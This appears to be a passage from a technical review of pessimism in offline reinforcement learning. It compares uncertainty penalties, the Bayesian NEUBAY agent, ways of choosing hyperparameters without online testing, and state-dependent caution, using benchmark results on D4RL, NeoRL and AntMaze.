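BRO's results suggest the opposite, as do those of Asad's group on Atari, where a single critic was enough. Differences in the networks may explain this. The ablation in *D2 Actor Critic* varied the type of critic and the use of the minimum but not the network's regularization, so it can't show whether the minimum would still help in a network regularized like BRO's. Nauman's group varied both the use of the minimum and the regularization, and found that the minimum usually no longer helped once the network was regularized.

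## Too much caution when the data are fixed

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't explore, so too much caution harms it differently than it would online. The learned policy stays close to the recorded behaviour even though better actions exist. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as part of how pessimism works, since a pessimistic policy avoids regions with little data, even if their true value might be high. The harm depends on how good the behaviour policy is. An agent loses little by copying a robot that walks almost as well as possible, but it loses more if the recorded robot mostly stumbles, because it learns to do the same.

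### A known arm and an unseen arm

Ni and colleagues isolated the problem in a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers where each play pays 0 or 1. Their dataset contained 1,000 plays of the first arm, which pays half the time, and none of the second. They trained an ensemble of reward models on these plays, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the second arm as about the first.

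A penalized agent values each arm at its average predicted reward minus λ times the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions. Suppose the predictions average 0.5 for the first arm and 0.6 for the second, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.2. The second arm has the higher value until λ reaches 0.1/0.18, or about 0.56. With any larger λ, the agent always plays the first arm, even if the second arm's true average reward is higher.

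Ni's alternative has no penalty and gives the policy a memory. Each training episode uses one model from the ensemble, so the unseen second arm pays well in some episodes and badly in others. The best policy tries the second arm a few times and then keeps whichever arm seems better, and it does the same on the real machine. The table shows the expected payout over 100 plays if the agent tries the second arm ten times and then always identifies the better arm.

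| Second arm pays | Penalized agent | Agent that tries the second arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 50 | 46 |
| 30% | 50 | 48 |
| 70% | 50 | 70 |
| 90% | 50 | 90 |

The loss is limited to the ten trials, while the gain lasts for the rest of the episode. In the actual experiment, Ni's group tested second arms that gave a reward between 1% and 99% of the time, again over 100 plays. The agent without a penalty earned slightly less than the penalized one when the second arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

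This advantage requires that the policy have enough time to use what its trials reveal, and that the trials do no lasting damage. A policy that makes a single irreversible decision gains nothing from memory. Averaging over models accounts for harm only if some of the models predict it, and models trained on data with no falls may not predict one. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

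### Averaging over models instead of planning for the worst

Worst-case planning and the Bayesian alternative start from the same set of plausible models but use it differently:

worst case: choose π to maximize the minimum over m of J(π, m)

Bayesian: choose π to maximize the average over m of J(π, m),

where J(π, m) is the return of policy π in model m, and the average weights each model by its probability given the data. Uehara and Sun's posterior-sampling algorithm also avoids the minimum, but its policies have no memory, so they can't change their behaviour when the evidence begins to favour one model.

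Ni and colleagues proved that, for some datasets, the Bayesian policy outperforms the worst-case one in the true environment. Their argument uses a version of the coverage ratio that divides a model's squared error along the policy's path by its squared error on the data. The worst-case guarantee depends on the largest ratio among the plausible models, while the Bayesian guarantee averages the models' errors before dividing.

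Suppose one model has an error of 0.02 on the path and 0.01 on the data, and another has 0.5 on the path and 0 on the data. The second model's ratio of path error to data error is infinite, so the worst-case ratio is too. If the first model has a probability of 90%, the average errors are 0.068 and 0.009, and the Bayesian ratio is about 7.6. But the Bayesian guarantee also requires the data to cover the policy that the agent ends up choosing. The theorem shows that favourable datasets exist, and the proof constructs one, but neither establishes how common they are.

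### How NEUBAY trains without a penalty

NEUBAY, the agent from the earlier tests of rollout length, follows this Bayesian principle:

1. It trains 128 dynamics models on the dataset and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out transitions.
2. It draws a recorded state, along with everything that happened earlier in that episode.
3. It picks one of the 100 models at random and uses it for the whole rollout.
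4. A policy with a memory of past states, actions and rewards chooses the actions.
5. The rollout continues until the episode ends or the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.
6. The actor and critics train on both the recorded and the simulated parts of the episode, with no uncertainty penalty.

MOPO picks a new model at every step, but NEUBAY has to keep the same one from step to step. If the second arm of the bandit followed a different model on each play, the policy could learn nothing about the next payout from the last one, so it would have no reason to experiment.

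Removing the penalty brings back the risk of overestimation. NEUBAY reduces this risk with long rollouts, which discount the critic's estimate for the final, edge-of-reach state. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 90% after ten steps, 53% after 64 and 8% after 256. Longer rollouts rely more on simulated rewards instead, but the dynamics model's errors can grow with rollout length.

To limit those errors, Ni and colleagues added layer normalization to the dynamics models, which limits how much each predicted step can change the state. The distance travelled can then grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. The researchers tested models from six datasets on three sets of recorded actions each. The largest errors exploded in 16 of the 18 cases without layer normalization and in none with it.

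NEUBAY did better when the disagreement threshold ended its rollouts than when their length was fixed. Across the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, it averaged 80.1 with the threshold, compared with 70.6 with rollouts of 256 steps, 24.8 with ten and 14.8 with three.

NEUBAY is still somewhat pessimistic, because its critics use REDQ's targets, which take the minimum of two estimates. Replacing REDQ with standard SAC lowered the average to 70.3 with long rollouts and to 23.6 with short ones. The results show that an agent can do without a penalty on uncertain predictions, but because both versions take the minimum, they don't show whether it can also do without any pessimism in its critics.

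### What happens when the penalty returns

Ni's group then added a penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. They divided the models' disagreement by its average over the dataset and subtracted λ times the result from each simulated reward. The table gives average normalized scores. The AntMaze row covers the four mazes on which the original version scored well above zero.

| Data | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
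|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL random | 31.9 | 38.9 | 35.7 | 24.7 | 6.7 |
| D4RL medium-replay | 94.0 | 90.1 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 51.2 |
| D4RL medium | 79.7 | 75.4 | 84.8 | 75.8 | 67.1 |
| D4RL medium-expert | 114.9 | 114.5 | 114.1 | 110.0 | 104.6 |
| All 12 D4RL locomotion datasets | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

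The D4RL average hardly changes for penalties up to λ = 0.2, largely because the score on Hopper's medium data rises from 54.2 to 105.8. On the other 11 datasets, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the average from 82.5 to 78.1.

The strongest penalty reduced the score by 79% on random data but by only 9% on medium-expert data. This fits the bandit example, because an agent that stays close to expert behaviour still does well, while one that stays close to random behaviour has learned almost nothing.

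There are exceptions in which a penalty improved the score. On random data from Hopper, the smallest penalty raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2, although the unpenalized score had a standard deviation of 28.5 across seeds. On NeoRL's low-quality Walker2d data, the strongest penalty raised the score from 43.9 to 53.2. For a robot hand trained on human demonstrations with a pen, λ = 1 raised the score from 20.8 to 35.9.

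In the mazes, even the smallest penalty ruined performance. Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's failures there to sparse rewards and the difficulty of predicting collisions with walls. The agent often stays near its starting point or runs into a wall, and a penalty further discourages it from leaving the familiar area.

### Quality and coverage

Some conservative methods beat NEUBAY on average. The best of them on D4RL's locomotion tasks was VIPO, which trains its dynamics models to agree with values learned from the data. It scored 83.6 to NEUBAY's 80.1 on those tasks, and led by 73.3 to 64.7 on NeoRL. The gap was much larger over all six AntMaze datasets, where LEQ, which learns cautious values from the lower end of its targets, scored 64.9 and NEUBAY scored 28.8. Comparing one method with the best of many favours the conservative side a little, but that can't explain the gap on AntMaze.

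Ni's group sorted all 33 datasets by quality, meaning how well the behaviour policy performed, and by coverage:

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

With low-quality data, the agent gains little from staying close to the recorded behaviour. With moderate coverage, the data include enough different actions for the models to predict the results of a new policy. Narrow data of medium quality are the worst case for an agent without a penalty, because copying the behaviour already gives a reasonable score and the models have little data on the alternatives. But a penalty does not always help with narrow data. On HalfCheetah's medium data, every penalty lowered NEUBAY's score, which was already below that of the best conservative method.

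The bandit example explains only part of these results. When Ni and colleagues replaced the policy with a memoryless one, the average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's locomotion tasks and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL's. The drop on D4RL comes entirely from Hopper's medium-replay dataset, without which the memoryless version scores slightly higher. So experimenting during deployment contributes little to NEUBAY's results on locomotion tasks. In the mazes, where the policy may need to learn the layout as it moves, removing the memory cut the score from 43.2 to 1.3.

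### Choosing the penalty without the environment

For each dataset, Ni's group chose two of NEUBAY's settings by testing policies in the true environment, which an offline user can't do. Picking the best of the five penalties for each D4RL locomotion dataset would give an average score of 86.8, compared with 80.4 for the best single penalty. Part of this gain is due to noise, because the highest of five noisy scores overstates true performance on average.

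Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* that most published offline scores involve similar tuning. The amount differs between papers, so the scores are often not comparable. They propose reporting performance as a function of the number of test episodes. For each method, they train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a range that is the same for every dataset. They then simulate a user who has eight of these policies and can test one at a time, for one episode each time. After each episode, the method's score is the true average return of the policy that looks best so far.

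Testing more policies can at first lead to a worse choice. When Jackson and colleagues trained ReBRAC on Hopper's medium data, some policies had a lower average return than the best ones but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy earns 80 in every episode, while five others each earn 100 in 30% of episodes and 50 in the rest, for an average of 65. A user who tests all six once and keeps the one with the highest return will pick one of the five worse policies 83% of the time.

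Under this procedure, no algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of test episodes on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Outside locomotion, the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth out of ten and never beat plain imitation of the data, regardless of how many test episodes the user could run.

The simplest way to choose settings without any tests is to pick the policy with the highest critic value. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops, uses only historical data and ranks candidate policies by their average critic value at the end of training. This is risky when the candidates differ in how cautious they are, because a smaller penalty tends to raise the critic's estimates whether or not the policy improves. In NEUBAY's tests, the versions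 with the shortest rollouts had the most inflated estimates and the lowest scores, so choosing by critic value would have tended to select the worst versions.

A second option is to estimate returns with a Bayesian model of the environment. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents two methods for this. SOReL uses the uncertainty in its model's predictions to approximate a policy's real return from the dataset alone, and TOReL extends this approach to choosing settings for other offline algorithms. The paper reports reliable estimates and much less need for online tuning. Ni and colleagues suggest this approach as a next step for NEUBAY, which it suits well because NEUBAY already has a set of plausible models. But a policy that has learned to exploit errors in those models would also get a high estimate from them, so the user would need models whose errors the policy has not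 exploited.

A small amount of real interaction is a compromise between these options and unlimited testing. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a fixed number of real steps and several policies trained with different settings. Each step can be used to compare the policies or improve one of them. More comparison lowers the risk of improving the wrong policy but leaves fewer steps for improvement.

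### Caution that varies by state

A single multiplier may be wrong even for a single dataset. The ensemble minimum already subtracts more where critics disagree more, but it converts disagreement into caution the same way everywhere. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount. It analyses a one-step problem with rotational symmetry, where lowering a network's values also affects its choices in states outside the training data. In this problem, there is a level of pessimism at which the policy almost certainly chooses wrongly in at least one test state. If the right choice in that state earns r and the state has weight w in the test, the policy loses at least w × r.

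*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) adapts IQL so that its caution depends on the state. IQL values a state using only the actions recorded there. When its setting τ is 0.5, the state's value is the average of those actions' values, and it approaches their maximum as τ approaches 1. For two equally common actions worth 0 and 10, the state's value is 10τ. UNIQ trains several value networks and lowers τ where they disagree. If τ can range from 0.5 to 0.9, this state would be worth nearly 9 when the networks agree and close to 5 when they disagree strongly.

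To gauge how large a disagreement is, UNIQ sets aside a fifth of the data and measures how far the networks' values are from the targets on those transitions. It then divides the disagreement in each state by a high percentile of these errors. This puts different tasks on a common scale, but Upadhyay acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee anything about any particular state.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL, 89.7 for ReBRAC and 92.9 for EDAC. The gain over IQL is uncertain. On Hopper's medium-replay data, UNIQ averaged 101.6 over three seeds in the main comparison, but only 59.3 in a separate test with one of those seeds. If both figures came from the same runs, the other two seeds would have averaged about 123, well above the 110.6 that NEUBAY reached on that dataset, so the figures probably come from different runs or different points in training.

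The separate tests all used a single seed, but they still show why it is hard to choose one level of caution. UNIQ also subtracts κ times the disagreement from its targets. Raising κ from 0 to 1 improved the score on Hopper's medium data from 45.4 to 54.9 but lowered it on the same robot's medium-replay data from 58.1 to 13.7. Upadhyay therefore set κ separately for each task, so varying τ by state did not remove the need for tuning. Varying τ did seem to help, since fixing it lowered the average score over four datasets from 59.4 to 49.1.

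*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) varies caution without an ensemble. Before training, its method measures how far each recorded state-action pair is from its nearest neighbours in the data. Pairs within a threshold distance get no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty grows with distance, and the method multiplies it by a factor that is larger where the data are sparse. IQL then trains on the reduced rewards. The penalty doesn't depend on any network, so the method can detect gaps in the data even where an ensemble's networks would agree on a wrong value. But an isolated pair can be a good one. If 99 of 100 recorded episodes fail and one succeeds by an unusual route, the penalty is largest for the actions that the agent most needs to learn.
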